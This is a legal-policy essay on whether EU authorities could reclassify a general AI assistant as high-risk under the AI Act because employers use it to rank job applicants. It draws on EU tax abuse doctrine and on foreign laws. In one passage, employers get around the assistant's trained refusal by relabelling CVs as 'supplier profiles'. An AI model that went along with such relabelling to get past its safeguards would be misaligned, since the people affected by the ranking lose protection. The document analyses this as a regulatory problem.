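Closer monitoring intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. To confirm the 475 correct flags in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would also have to read 1,990 flagged conversations that have nothing to do with ranking applicants, some of them about illness, debt or divorce. The correctly flagged conversations contain the CVs of applicants who are not the provider's customers and may not know that the assistant has their details.

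Clio avoids most of this by having models read the data and by publishing only patterns. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal information might still get past several of the safeguards, particularly if they fail together. It also mentions group privacy, since a summary may reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

How much an authority must intrude on users' privacy depends on what it wants to prove. To show that 0.5% of conversations involve ranking job applicants, it needs only an aggregate figure, which a system like Clio could supply from a large enough sample. To act against particular employers, it needs their names, which Clio is designed to remove. A provider may prefer to have neither the figure nor the names, especially if they could be used against it.

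### Traffic, employers or applicants

Even with perfect data, an authority has to decide what to count, and different units can give quite different answers about the same activity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions in a study of research use and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. Scientists ranked forming ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

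In the running example, suppose each conversation about ranking covers four applicants, so the employers rank 400,000 applicants a month. The table shows how three changes would affect each measure.

| Situation | Share of traffic | Employers or agencies ranking | Applicants ranked per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.5% | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| All other traffic grows tenfold | 0.05% | 4,000 | 400,000 |
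| Employers paste in forty CVs at a time instead of four | 0.05% | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| One recruitment agency does all the ranking | 0.5% | 1 | 400,000 |

Share of traffic is the easiest measure for a provider to produce and the least informative about harm. Recruitment's share can fall by nine-tenths because the assistant becomes popular for recipes, even though job applicants are no better off. The share is some evidence of whether recruitment is a large part of what the product is for, which is closer to the idea of an intended purpose.

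The number of employers is more useful for planning enforcement, since each one may need an inspection or at least a letter. It also helps distinguish a widespread habit from one customer's decision. But it gives a shop that hires two people a year the same weight as an agency that screens thousands every week.

The number of applicants is the measure closest to the concern behind recital 57, but it is also the hardest to obtain. A provider could count CVs, but the same person may apply to twenty employers, and an employer may run the same forty CVs through the assistant three times before accepting a ranking. Any record of whether someone missed an interview because of the ranking would be in the employer's files.

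## Whether the tax doctrine transfers to AI systems

Even with perfect data on use, an authority would have to explain why the employers' ranking of applicants should change the legal position of a provider that told them not to do it. Substance over form offers an explanation, but the courts developed the doctrine for taxpayers who had arranged their own affairs. Evelyn Gregory chose the form, carried out the plan and would have kept the tax saving if the courts had accepted the arrangement. With a general assistant, the provider writes the exclusion but the employers decide how to use the system, and both may benefit.

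Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study a related idea under the AI Act, "avoision", which is conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its intent. They include only tactics that would save a company money. They expect some companies to present high-risk education tools as general-purpose products, and some providers to define their intended purposes narrowly so that customers take over their duties. They found little documented avoision of the Act so far, so they rely partly on examples from other fields. They propose clearer rules, technical standards and independent assessments, but do not apply the courts' tests for abuse to these tactics.

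### Who creates the form and who creates the facts

Tax documents usually describe something that exists apart from them. If a company calls a payment interest, a court can check whether anyone made a loan. But a provider that excludes recruitment from the permitted uses of its AI system is setting a rule for employers, not describing what they do, so the exclusion does not become false when they ignore it.

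The exclusion is also part of the legal test, since a system's class under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. A tax authority that disregards a fictitious loan corrects a false description, but an authority that disregarded a sincere exclusion would ignore one of the facts that determine the system's class.

In one of the tax cases, someone else created the decisive facts. In *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2000), a German exporter had sold starch products to two Swiss companies that shared an address in Lucerne, and those companies sent the goods back into the Community. The exporter said it had not known what the buyers intended, and argued that the authorities could not reclaim the export refund from it because it had not re-imported anything.

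The Court rejected the argument about re-importation. The return of the goods was only one sign that the rules had not achieved their purpose, and it was the exporter that had received the refund. But the German court still had to find that the exporter itself intended to gain from an artificial operation, for instance by colluding with the buyers. In the assistant's case, the conduct of the 4,000 employers could help prove that the high-risk rules are failing applicants, but it could not by itself prove that the provider had abused those rules.

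The benefit is harder to measure too. The exporter's benefit was a refund of about DM 320,000, which German customs reclaimed. A provider's benefit is the compliance cost it avoids, which Yew and colleagues, citing earlier estimates, put at up to €400,000 for some systems. Suppose each of the 4,000 employers pays €300 a year for the assistant, but only 5% of them subscribe in order to rank applicants. Those customers would bring in €60,000 a year, so the provider would need almost seven years to recover €400,000. It might well prefer to lose them, and the exclusion would then have an ordinary commercial explanation.

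### Four providers with the same exclusion

The comparison with tax depends heavily on how the provider behaves. In each of the following cases, the provider's terms exclude recruitment, but 4,000 employers use the system to rank applicants anyway.

**The provider quietly invites the use.** Its sales staff tell personnel managers to ignore the exclusion and show them how to produce a shortlist. This would very probably meet the two-part test for abuse in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Halifax plc, Leeds Permanent Development Services Ltd and County Wide Property Investments* (2006), because the provider escapes the high-risk rules contrary to their purpose and has no other evident reason for an exclusion it tells customers to ignore. But an authority would hardly need the test, since sales statements already count towards the system's intended purpose. The abuse principle would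 add more if the provider invited the use only through the design, for example if the assistant automatically turned any stack of CVs into a ranked list and the provider never mentioned the feature.

**The provider knows, profits and does nothing.** Its usage reports show the ranking, and its account managers renew the contracts. The closest tax rule comes from *Kittel* (*Joined Cases C-439/04 and C-440/04*, 2006), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a trader loses its right to deduct VAT if objective evidence shows that it knew, or should have known, that its purchase was connected with VAT fraud. TaxLive's *Schoenimport 'Italmoda' Mariano Previti* reports that the Court applied the same test to exemptions and refunds in *Italmoda*, even where national law contains no such rule. Monckton Chambers' *“Should have known” test for VAT fraud covers all VAT rights* explains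 that the fraudster can be any other trader in the supply chain.

This rule fits the split between provider and employers better than *Halifax* does, since a trader can lose its rights because of someone else's conduct. However, it requires fraud. An employer that ranks applicants in breach of the provider's terms may not be evading any duty under the AI Act, particularly if a manager only pastes in CVs. The consequence is also narrower than an override. The trader loses its rights in the transaction connected with the fraud and keeps them in its other business, so an equivalent rule would affect the provider's dealings with those employers but not other uses of the assistant.

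Knowledge and profit are therefore not abuse in themselves, though they can be evidence of it. If the provider closes accounts for sending spam but has never closed one for ranking applicants, an authority could reasonably doubt that the exclusion is sincere.

**The provider tries to stop the use.** It trains the assistant to refuse to rank job applicants and closes the accounts of employers that persist. Some employers get around this by relabelling the CVs "supplier profiles". The provider's exclusion of this use is not artificial, so only the facts have changed. VAT law treats such changes separately from abuse. In *Halifax*, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that, where there is no fraud or abuse, a trader keeps its right to deduct VAT, subject to later adjustments under the directive. For example, a company that buys an office for its taxed business and later uses it for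 exempt services may have to repay part of the VAT it deducted, even though nobody accuses it of avoidance.

Legislators could write a similar adjustment rule for AI systems. It would need its own justification, because the VAT rule responds to a change in what the taxpayer does with its own property, while the provider in this example has changed its conduct only by resisting.

**The provider has released open weights and cannot see the use.** A model by itself cannot be classified as high-risk, so the question arises only if the provider released a complete system, such as a model packaged with a chat interface. People run the system on their own computers, and the provider may earn nothing from them. The provider has no records that could show it knew about the employers, so the employers' conduct is again only a change of facts.

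The exception would be a provider that chose this form of release to avoid seeing who used the system for recruitment. Yew and colleagues warn that companies may deliberately ignore illegitimate use to hide their links to the EU market, and the same tactic could conceal a high-risk use. An authority would need evidence of the motive, because providers publish weights for many other reasons. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from most of its rules unless they are high-risk, so an override would take the provider from almost no duties to the full set. The provider could not correct copies that people had already downloaded.

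### The true class of a system with thousands of uses

When a tax authority sets aside an artificial arrangement, it can usually identify what really happened. In *Halifax*, the British authorities argued that independent builders had supplied the construction work directly to the bank. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points to a difficulty in doing the same for AI, since it is unclear what purpose to assign to a system that its provider built for unlimited uses.

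An authority could treat the assistant as high-risk if customers used it for any listed purpose. Then 4,000 employers would determine the status of a product that 196,000 other customers use for something else. The authority could instead classify the assistant by its main use. The assistant would then not be high-risk, even if employers used it to rank 400,000 applicants a month, because ranking accounts for only 0.5% of the conversations.

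VAT law deals with mixed use by dividing the tax. A business that makes both taxed and exempt supplies can deduct only the share of VAT that relates to the taxed ones. This works for a sum of money, but a provider cannot carry out a fraction of a conformity assessment.

The remaining option is to classify each use separately, so that the assistant is high-risk when an employer ranks applicants with it but not when the same employer drafts a letter with it. This option fits the facts best, but it makes the classification depend on what the employer does, so the employer is the obvious party to hold responsible. Article 25 already takes this approach when an employer gives the assistant a new purpose. Substance over form, applied consistently, is therefore a better argument for regulating employers than for reclassifying the provider's whole product.

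The remedy raises a similar problem, because an authority has to restore the situation that would have existed without the abuse. If the provider could not have relied on its exclusion, it might have tested the assistant for recruitment and sold it as a high-risk system, or it might equally have blocked ranking. An authority would have to choose between these outcomes, and the assistant would be high-risk only in the first.

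### Abuse of law without a clause in the AI Act

The AI Act contains no general rule against abuse, but an EU authority might not need one. The leading case is *Cussens* (C-251/16), decided on 22 November 2017. Three men had built 15 holiday homes in Ireland. Under Irish law, a sale was free of VAT if an earlier supply of the property had been taxed, and a long lease counted as a supply. According to VATupdate, the men leased the homes to an associated company for 20 years and one month on 8 March 2002, and the company leased them back the same day for two years. The parties cancelled both leases on 3 April, and the men sold all the homes in May. Under this arrangement, they owed VAT only on the long lease.

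The Irish tax authority disregarded the leases and demanded VAT on the sales. Ireland had no legislation that let it do so, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it did not need any, because the ban on abusive practices is a general principle of EU law. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *The prohibition of abusive practices in the sphere of VAT is applicable* (2017), the principle covers rights and advantages under EU law whether they come from the Treaties, a directive or a regulation, which is the form the AI Act takes.

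Other authorities support a wide reading. De la Feria (2020) argues in *EU General Anti-(Tax) Avoidance Mechanisms* that the principle applies in all areas of EU law, although courts may apply it more strictly in some than in others. In cases on the free movement of persons, for example, the Court had often heard arguments about abuse but had never found any. *Prohibition of abusive practices as a “general principle” of EU law*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, reports that the Court's Grand Chamber has since confirmed the principle in *Altun* and *N Luxembourg 1*. The lack of a clause in the AI Act is therefore not a decisive objection.

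Avoiding a burden does not by itself rule out applying the principle to a provider, since the sellers in *Cussens* were also avoiding one. But their sales were taxable unless exempt, and the Court refused the exemption. An AI system is high-risk only if it meets the conditions in Article 6. The principle therefore fits a provider that abuses the Article 6(3) exemption for modest tasks better than one that denies its system has any Annex III purpose.

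*Cussens* also limits what an authority can do after it has set the artificial part aside. The Court held that the remaining transactions may be taxed under the relevant provisions of national law, so the principle did not create a new tax. For the assistant, the relevant provision would still be Article 6, which requires a listed intended purpose. Even after disregarding a provider's exclusion, the authority therefore has to find a recruitment purpose in what the provider has said. It can find one in the statements of sales staff who invite ranking, but if the exclusion is sincere, the employers' conduct does not provide one.

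The Court made motive easier to prove in one respect by telling the Irish courts to consider the aim of the leases separately from the sales that followed. An authority could likewise ask why a provider wrote the exclusion, even if the provider had good reasons for selling the assistant. But under *Halifax* there is no abuse where the conduct may have another explanation, and a provider that has never tested how well its assistant ranks applicants has a good reason to forbid that use.

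Penalties are a further limit, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Emsland-Stärke* that they need a clear legal basis of their own. An authority that relied only on the general principle could therefore not fine a provider for selling the assistant without a conformity assessment. The fines for circumvention in Article 80 would not apply to a provider that has not used the Article 6(3) exemption.

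An order to comply in future falls between repayment and a penalty. It does not punish the provider, but it requires much more than returning money, since the provider would have to build a risk management system and test the assistant for recruitment. In *Halifax*, the Court also required rules with financial consequences to be certain and foreseeable. This requirement would give a strong argument to a provider that had done its best to prevent ranking, and a court would very probably require legislation before letting an authority reclassify that provider's assistant. A provider that had secretly invited ranking could not rely on it, because the Court in *Cussens* rejected legal certainty as a defence for abusive transactions.

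## The argument for an override, premise by premise

Under present law, a court would probably not let an authority reclassify an assistant whose provider sincerely and consistently excludes recruitment. EU legislators could give authorities that power. The argument for doing so can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems harm people through the way others use them, so legal protection should depend on use.
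2. Declaring a harmless purpose costs almost nothing, so providers will under-declare, meaning that they will leave out high-risk purposes their systems in fact serve.
3. Providers know about the high-risk use and profit from it.
4. Providers can reduce the harm more cheaply than deployers can.
5. Authorities can use the power predictably.
6. Therefore authorities should be able to class a system as high-risk because of observed use, even if its provider excludes that use.

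The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the five premises, because it also depends on the assumption that an override would protect people better than milder measures, such as enforcing the law against employers.

### Protection and use

An applicant who misses an interview loses the same thing whether the employer used CV-sorting software or a general assistant. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that an agent that screens CVs must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. That difference in duties is easy to defend because the uses differ. It is much harder to defend in the running example, where the use is the same and only the declared purpose differs.

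According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the law directly requires only high-risk systems to be accurate. If the assistant is not classified as high-risk, the AI Act does not require its provider to check whether it ranks applicants well.

But harm is not closely tied to the uses listed in Annex III either. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes lawyers who used GPT-4 to help write briefs and cited nonexistent cases it had generated. The lawyers were not deciding anyone's case, yet the errors could have damaged their clients. The paper also mentions a radio host about whom ChatGPT produced a false accusation of embezzlement. An override tied to Annex III would probably have helped none of these people, so premise 1 supports concern about a wider range of uses than such an override could address.

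Critics of an override can object that the high-risk duties make no sense without a defined purpose. Boine and Rolnick, writing about a draft of the Act, show that many of these duties depend on one. The purpose determines what the provider must test, how accurate the system must be and how long the provider must keep its logs. A recruitment tool may need to be more accurate than one that recognises songs. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that accuracy requires a standard for telling right outputs from wrong ones, and that many tasks given to agents have no such standard. If an authority told a provider only that its general assistant was now high-risk, the provider would not know what to test.

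However, an authority that relied on observed use would have to name the use. Once the authority has found that 4,000 employers use the assistant to rank applicants, the provider can test how it ranks them. The provider could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and count how often the ranking changes. It could also compare the assistant's shortlists with those of experienced recruiters. The objection is therefore decisive against making the assistant high-risk for everything it can do, but much weaker against an override limited to one established use.

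It keeps some force even then. Employers write their own prompts, and a good test result for warehouse jobs in Polish is little evidence of how well the system works for nursing jobs in Portuguese. The provider can also choose new test data at any time, but it cannot choose representative training data for a model it has already trained. Some providers could comply only by retraining the model or adding a separate component for recruitment.

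Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argue that duties triggered by high-risk use come too late, because by then any bias in the data or the model has spread into many applications. But they think treating every generative system as high-risk could lead to over-regulation. They propose a separate "general-risk" category with duties designed for such systems.

The EU has since given general-purpose models their own rules, but these do not require anyone to test how well a chatbot ranks applicants. The point about timing is still a reason not to rely on an override alone, since an override would do nothing for applicants whom employers had already rejected. It is a weaker reason to have no override at all, because future applicants would still benefit from one.

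### When under-declaring pays

The second premise is about incentives. Suppose a provider must choose between declaring a high-risk purpose and leaving it out. If it declares the purpose, it pays the cost of compliance, C. If it does not, it pays nothing unless an authority corrects the classification, in which case it pays C plus a fine, F. If the probability of correction is q, its expected cost is q(C + F). Under-declaring is cheaper on average when

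q(C + F) < C, or q < C / (C + F).

With an invented compliance cost of €2 million and a fine of €15 million, a provider saves money by under-declaring if it expects authorities to catch fewer than 2/17, or about 12%, of such cases. The maximum fine can be higher for very large companies and is usually lower for small and medium-sized ones, and an authority might impose far less than the maximum. With a fine of €1 million, the threshold rises to 67%.

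If there is no fine, a provider gains by under-declaring unless correction is certain. This is a realistic case, because a provider that made an honest mistake pays no fine under Article 80 if it complies by the deadline. Even if correction is certain, it may not deter a provider if it comes late. At 5% interest, delaying a €2 million cost for three years is worth about €270,000, and the provider also avoids any recurring compliance costs for those years.

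A real exclusion also costs the provider profit, since some customers obey it and buy another product. If the lost profit is R, the threshold falls to (C − R) / (C + F). With R at €500,000, the threshold is about 9% instead of 12%. In the running example, R may be close to zero because the 4,000 employers rank applicants despite the exclusion.

The formula also assumes that an honest provider complies, but blocking the use may cost less. If blocking costs €200,000 and compliance costs €2 million, under-declaring pays only if the chance of correction is below about 1.3% (0.2/15.2). A modest risk of a large fine could therefore change what providers do. Many would then block ranking rather than make it more accurate, and applicants would benefit only if employers turned to something better.

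Under present law, q is close to zero for a provider with a consistent exclusion, because an authority has no wrong classification to correct. An override would raise q. But the formula applies to a provider that would otherwise declare the purpose, and some providers exclude recruitment simply because they have not tested their systems for it.

Some evidence suggests that providers respond to these incentives. Luca Bertuzzi of MLex reported in January 2025 that some providers of general-purpose systems were already trying to reduce their regulatory exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their policies. Two years earlier, Helberger and Diakopoulos had warned that the draft they discussed let a provider opt out of the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. They thought this left the provider's incentive to consider safety "potentially close to zero". Neither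 source shows how many exclusions are insincere.

Tax economists have asked whether a doctrine to deal with such behaviour is worth having. *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (Weisbach, 2002) analyses the economic substance doctrine by its effect on the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly taxable income responds to tax rates. If people can easily shelter income, a higher rate produces more sheltering and less revenue. A stronger doctrine weakens this response and makes the tax system more efficient. The equivalent response in AI regulation would be how many providers drop "recruitment" from their materials when compliance becomes more expensive.

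Weisbach also points out that the doctrines cannot pick out avoidance perfectly, so taxpayers distort their behaviour in response to them. Providers facing an override might likewise remove useful features or choose a form of release that hides what customers do. O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, goes further and argues that the economic substance doctrine has no basis in economics, since a transaction that is profitable only after tax need not waste resources. That criticism is mainly about the profit test, which an override would not use. But O'Reilly also doubts that denying the tax benefits makes taxation less wasteful. Supporters of an override would similarly have to show that it would improve how employers treat applicants, not only that it would catch providers that chose their words carefully.

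### What the provider knows

How far premise 3 holds depends on how the provider delivers the system. A provider that runs the assistant on its own servers can usually estimate how many customers use it to rank applicants, though classifier errors and privacy limit what it can learn. It cannot do this for customers whose conversations it has agreed not to keep, or for people who run a downloaded copy. The provider's profit from applicant ranking also varies. A recruitment agency may pay for the assistant only because it ranks applicants, while a shop that hires twice a year would probably subscribe anyway.

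A provider's terms are poor evidence of what it knows about how customers use its system. Helberger and Diakopoulos describe OpenAI's policy in early 2023, which imposed extra duties on customers who used its models in categories of "greater risk", such as therapy, finance and news. The list shows that the company foresaw these uses, but not how common they were. If an authority treated a ban on a use as proof that the provider knew of it, providers would write vaguer terms.

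A serious objection to this premise is that companies will avoid learning how their products are used if that knowledge brings duties, as with the FDA's old rule on off-label use. Suppose a provider could study its customers' use for €50,000 and thinks there is a 30% chance of finding widespread ranking. If that finding would oblige it to spend €2 million on compliance, the study has an expected cost of €650,000, which the provider can avoid by not doing the study.

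The law can remove most of this incentive by judging providers by what they could have discovered with reasonable effort, as the VAT rule on fraud does. Ignorance is then no defence, and the study costs the provider only €50,000 more than not looking. The drawback is that the law would encourage providers to examine their customers' conversations.

Another option is to require monitoring whatever the system's class, so that a provider gains nothing by not knowing how its system is used. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggest such a duty for very large generative models, based on the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms. The EU has partly adopted this approach. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks providers of the most capable models to keep monitoring risks after release. But all of these providers must assess the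 same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider could assess all four without checking whether employers use its chatbot to choose whom to interview.

### Who can reduce the harm most cheaply

Premise 4 rests on an idea from the economics of accidents. Calabresi and Hirschoff argued in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare that cost with the cost of preventing the accident and to act on the comparison. The test does not depend on fault, so it could justify imposing duties on a provider that has done nothing dishonest.

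For some harms the provider is clearly the better choice. If the assistant ranks women below equally qualified men, the provider might find and correct the bias once for €200,000. If the 4,000 employers each had to test for it at a cost of €2,000, they would spend €8 million and still be unable to change the model. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can prevent some risks, such as prohibited content, more reliably in the model than in each product built on it. It also warns, drawing on American experience with software, that moving responsibility to users undermines risk management if they lack practical control.

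An exclusion in the terms gives the provider little reason to act. A driver who is liable only for careless driving has no reason to drive less, although every extra trip adds some risk. Similarly, a provider that only has to write a clear exclusion has no legal reason to care whether 4,000 or 40,000 employers ignore it.

Employers control other parts of the harm, because they decide which vacancies to use the assistant for, whether to read the CVs themselves and whom to interview. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that deployers understand the context better, and that nobody can finish managing the risks before a system is in use. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) discuss "bilateral accidents", in which both sides' behaviour affects the risk, in an encyclopedia entry on liability. If the law protects one side from the consequences, that side has less reason to be careful. A manager who hears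 that the assistant now complies with the rules for recruitment might stop reading the CVs ranked below tenth.

But an override would add to most employers' duties and remove none. At present, the manager who pastes in forty CVs probably has none of the duties of a high-risk deployer, because those apply only to high-risk systems. After an override, the manager's employer would have to arrange competent oversight and tell applicants about the system. It would also have to use the system as the provider intends, which *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) mentions as a duty of deployers. The provider's instructions would still forbid ranking, so the employer would have to stop ranking applicants with the assistant until the provider had tested it and rewritten the instructions.

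The objection is stronger for an employer that has written the assistant into its hiring policy. Under Article 25, that employer has probably become a provider, but if an override had already made the assistant high-risk, the employer might have only a deployer's lighter duties. In that case, the override would shift responsibility away from the company making the decisions.

Business groups would rather regulate each high-risk application than the general product. BSA proposes that customers take over the provider's duties. That works well for a company that builds a screening tool on the assistant, but badly for the manager with forty CVs, because the manager hasn't built a tool.

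*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) takes a middle position on people who modify foundation models. It recommends voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers, and says that any regulation of upstream developers should include some requirements to reduce the risks from later modifications. An employer that only writes a prompt does not modify the model, but the idea of dividing duties still applies.

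Critics of the economic approach doubt that anyone can identify the cheapest cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by Rizzo, lists this among the elusive problems courts face when technology and foreseeability are uncertain. In AI, the cheapest cost avoider could change within a few years, for instance if employers could buy cheap tools for testing a chatbot's rankings. An authority can still judge with some confidence who can do a particular task at lower cost. For correcting bias in the ranking, it is the provider, and for making sure that someone reads the CVs, it is the employer. Premise 4 is therefore true of some of the harm, and it supports adding duties for providers more than moving all of the duties.

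### Whether providers could predict the outcome

The last premise can only be a claim about what careful drafting could achieve, because nobody has written the power yet. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court or an authority decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, as with "drive safely". People are more likely to follow a rule than a standard if they can find out more cheaply what the rule requires. But a rule usually costs more to design, and it can cover too much or too little.

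An override for "significant" high-risk use would be a standard, and providers would learn what "significant" meant from the first few decisions. An override for systems that at least 1,000 employers use to rank applicants would be a rule, but providers would still face uncertainty because they would know the threshold but not next year's count. That count would depend on the choices of thousands of strangers, some of whom hide what they are doing, so providers could not reliably monitor or control it.

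This uncertainty affects small providers most. Suppose a company with 20 employees expects to earn €150,000 from a new assistant and sees a 10% chance of having to spend €2 million on compliance. Its expected compliance cost is €200,000, so it would do better not to launch. It could also launch with a filter that rejects anything resembling a CV, but then job-seekers couldn't get help with their own. The same risk would hardly affect the decision of a large company that expects to earn €50 million.

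*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes two options for companies that build platforms for AI agents without knowing how customers will use them. They can restrict the intended purpose, both by contract and technically, or design for the strictest duties they can foresee. If they do neither, according to the paper, a customer's high-risk use may retroactively make them responsible as providers of a high-risk system. Under today's rules, that overstates the risk for a provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses, but it would accurately describe an override that applied to past sales.

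BSA claims that no provider can prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. The blogger abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, disagrees in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. He writes that companies already train their models to refuse to explain how to make bombs, so they can block other uses too. In his view, a provider may meet the high-risk duties for the high-risk parts alone, meet them for the whole system, or block high-risk uses, but should not sell an unrestricted product without meeting them.

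Both are arguing about the Commission's draft guidelines, but each is partly right about an override. A provider can make ranking rarer by training the assistant to refuse. But students, careers advisers and applicants all have good reasons to compare CVs, whereas almost nobody has an innocent reason to ask for bomb-making instructions. A filter as accurate as the classifier described earlier would block about four harmless conversations for each one that ranked applicants. BSA's objection would succeed if a provider could escape an override only by stopping every case, but it would mostly fail if reasonable efforts were enough.

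Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by applying an override only to the future and only after a warning, but a provider that waited for the warning would then pay no fine. Setting F to zero in the formula makes under-declaring profitable again, so a power that is fair to surprised providers does little to deter cynical ones. The conflict is less severe if the fine depends on the provider's conduct, because a provider with a sincere exclusion has made no false declaration to deter, and one that wrote its exclusion as a pretext can hardly claim to be surprised.

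### Which systems the argument covers

Premise 1 holds for any system employers use to rank applicants, apart from the harms that Annex III misses. The other premises depend on the product and the provider's conduct. The table applies them to a narrow tool with a misleading label and to the four providers from the comparison with tax law.

| System and provider | Is the declaration a pretext? | Does the provider know and profit? | Can it cheaply reduce the harm? | Could it predict an override? |
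|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-scoring tool sold as a "workflow aid" | Very probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant, provider quietly invites ranking | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| General assistant, provider knows and does nothing | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Only after a warning |
| General assistant, provider tries to stop ranking | No | It knows of some, and may earn little | It has already taken the cheap steps | Hardly |
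| Downloadable system the provider cannot monitor | Usually not | It does not know, and may earn nothing | Only before release | No |

The argument is strongest for the first two systems, where an override is least needed. An authority can already disregard the label on the CV tool, and it can disregard a provider's exclusion if the provider's own sales talk contradicts it. An override would add something only if the provider invited ranking purely through the product's design.

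Most of the premises fail for the provider that resists the use and the one that cannot see it. The applicants may suffer just as much, but reclassification would impose a large cost on a company that could do little more for them. An authority would do better to pursue the employers.

The remaining case is a provider that runs the assistant on its own servers, can see that thousands of employers use it to rank applicants, and does nothing. The unstated assumption matters most in this case. Acting against one provider is far less work than inspecting 4,000 employers, many of which have no duties under the Act. But a narrower duty to respond to known high-risk use might provide much of the same protection without making the assistant high-risk for the 196,000 customers who never use it to rank anyone.

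## How an override power could be written

Legislators outside the EU have also had to decide who may correct an AI system's risk class and on what grounds. Brazil's bill and the laws of South Korea and Vietnam start from the company's own assessment, as EU law does. Colorado makes its duties depend on what people use a system for.

### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023 contains the broadest power, at least in its original form. *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the developer first classifies its own system. Under *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), the authority could then reclassify the system after notifying the provider, and could order an algorithmic impact assessment to help its investigation. If the system turned out to be high-risk, the provider would have to meet stricter governance duties. It could also face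 a penalty if its own assessment had been fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

The clause sets no standard of evidence. Because the bill defines high-risk systems as those used for listed purposes, including recruitment, an authority could argue that observed use for one of those purposes is enough to reclassify a system. But a provider would have no way to tell how much of that use would lead to reclassification.

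None of this is law yet. The Senate passed a later text in December 2024, and Chambers' *Artificial intelligence* says a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies is reviewing it. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* says the bill will probably slip to 2027 if the Chamber misses its window for approval.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" partly by its area of use. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the term covers systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in one of ten listed areas, or in others the government adds by decree. One of the ten is judgments about individuals, such as employment and loan assessments.

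*New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025), a newspaper report, says providers must assess in advance whether their products qualify. Companies said in the report that the criteria were still broad. A company in doubt can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation. The ministry considers the area of use and the impact, severity and frequency of the risks. It generally has 30 days to reply, which can be extended once by another 30 days. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that the ministry can consult an expert committee and has published criteria and examples for each sector, including recruitment.

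The confirmation procedure starts with a request from the company, so it is more useful to a provider that wants certainty than to an authority that suspects a provider of misclassifying its product. Where misclassification is suspected, the minister can open a fact-finding investigation in response to a report, a complaint or the ministry's own suspicion, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The investigation concerns breaches of the Act's duties, so the ministry would presumably have to decide whether the system was high-impact as part of it.

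### Vietnam

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 March 2026, expressly allows authorities to correct an AI system's risk class. The provider classifies its system as high, medium or low risk before putting it into service. If an inspection reveals "discrepancies or dishonest declaration", the authorities must request reclassification, ask for more documents or suspend the system's use.

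"Discrepancies" could include a difference between the purpose a provider declared and how its customers use the system. For medium- and high-risk systems, the provider must prepare a dossier on the intended purpose, the context of deployment and the people affected, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). An inspector can compare that dossier with actual use. A provider that classifies its system as low risk needs no dossier, so inspectors have the least documentation to check when a provider understates the risk most. The same is true under the AI Act.

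Nam Dương, in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, describes Vietnam's implementing decree, under which a deployer that changes a system's purpose and so creates new or higher risks must work with the provider to review the system's classification. The EU would instead treat that deployer as the new provider. Vietnam's approach might suit an employer that knows the jobs it is filling but has never seen the training data.

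The decree also limits the effect of reclassification by defining high-risk systems as those on a list issued by the prime minister. The list took effect on 15 August 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* gives the sectors as transport, ethnicity and religion, education, healthcare, banking and judicial proceedings. Recruitment is not among them, so the assistant in the running example would not become high-risk in Vietnam however many employers used it to rank applicants.

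### Colorado

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, which would have regulated "high-risk" systems, before it applied. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave the 1 January date in *A view from DC*.

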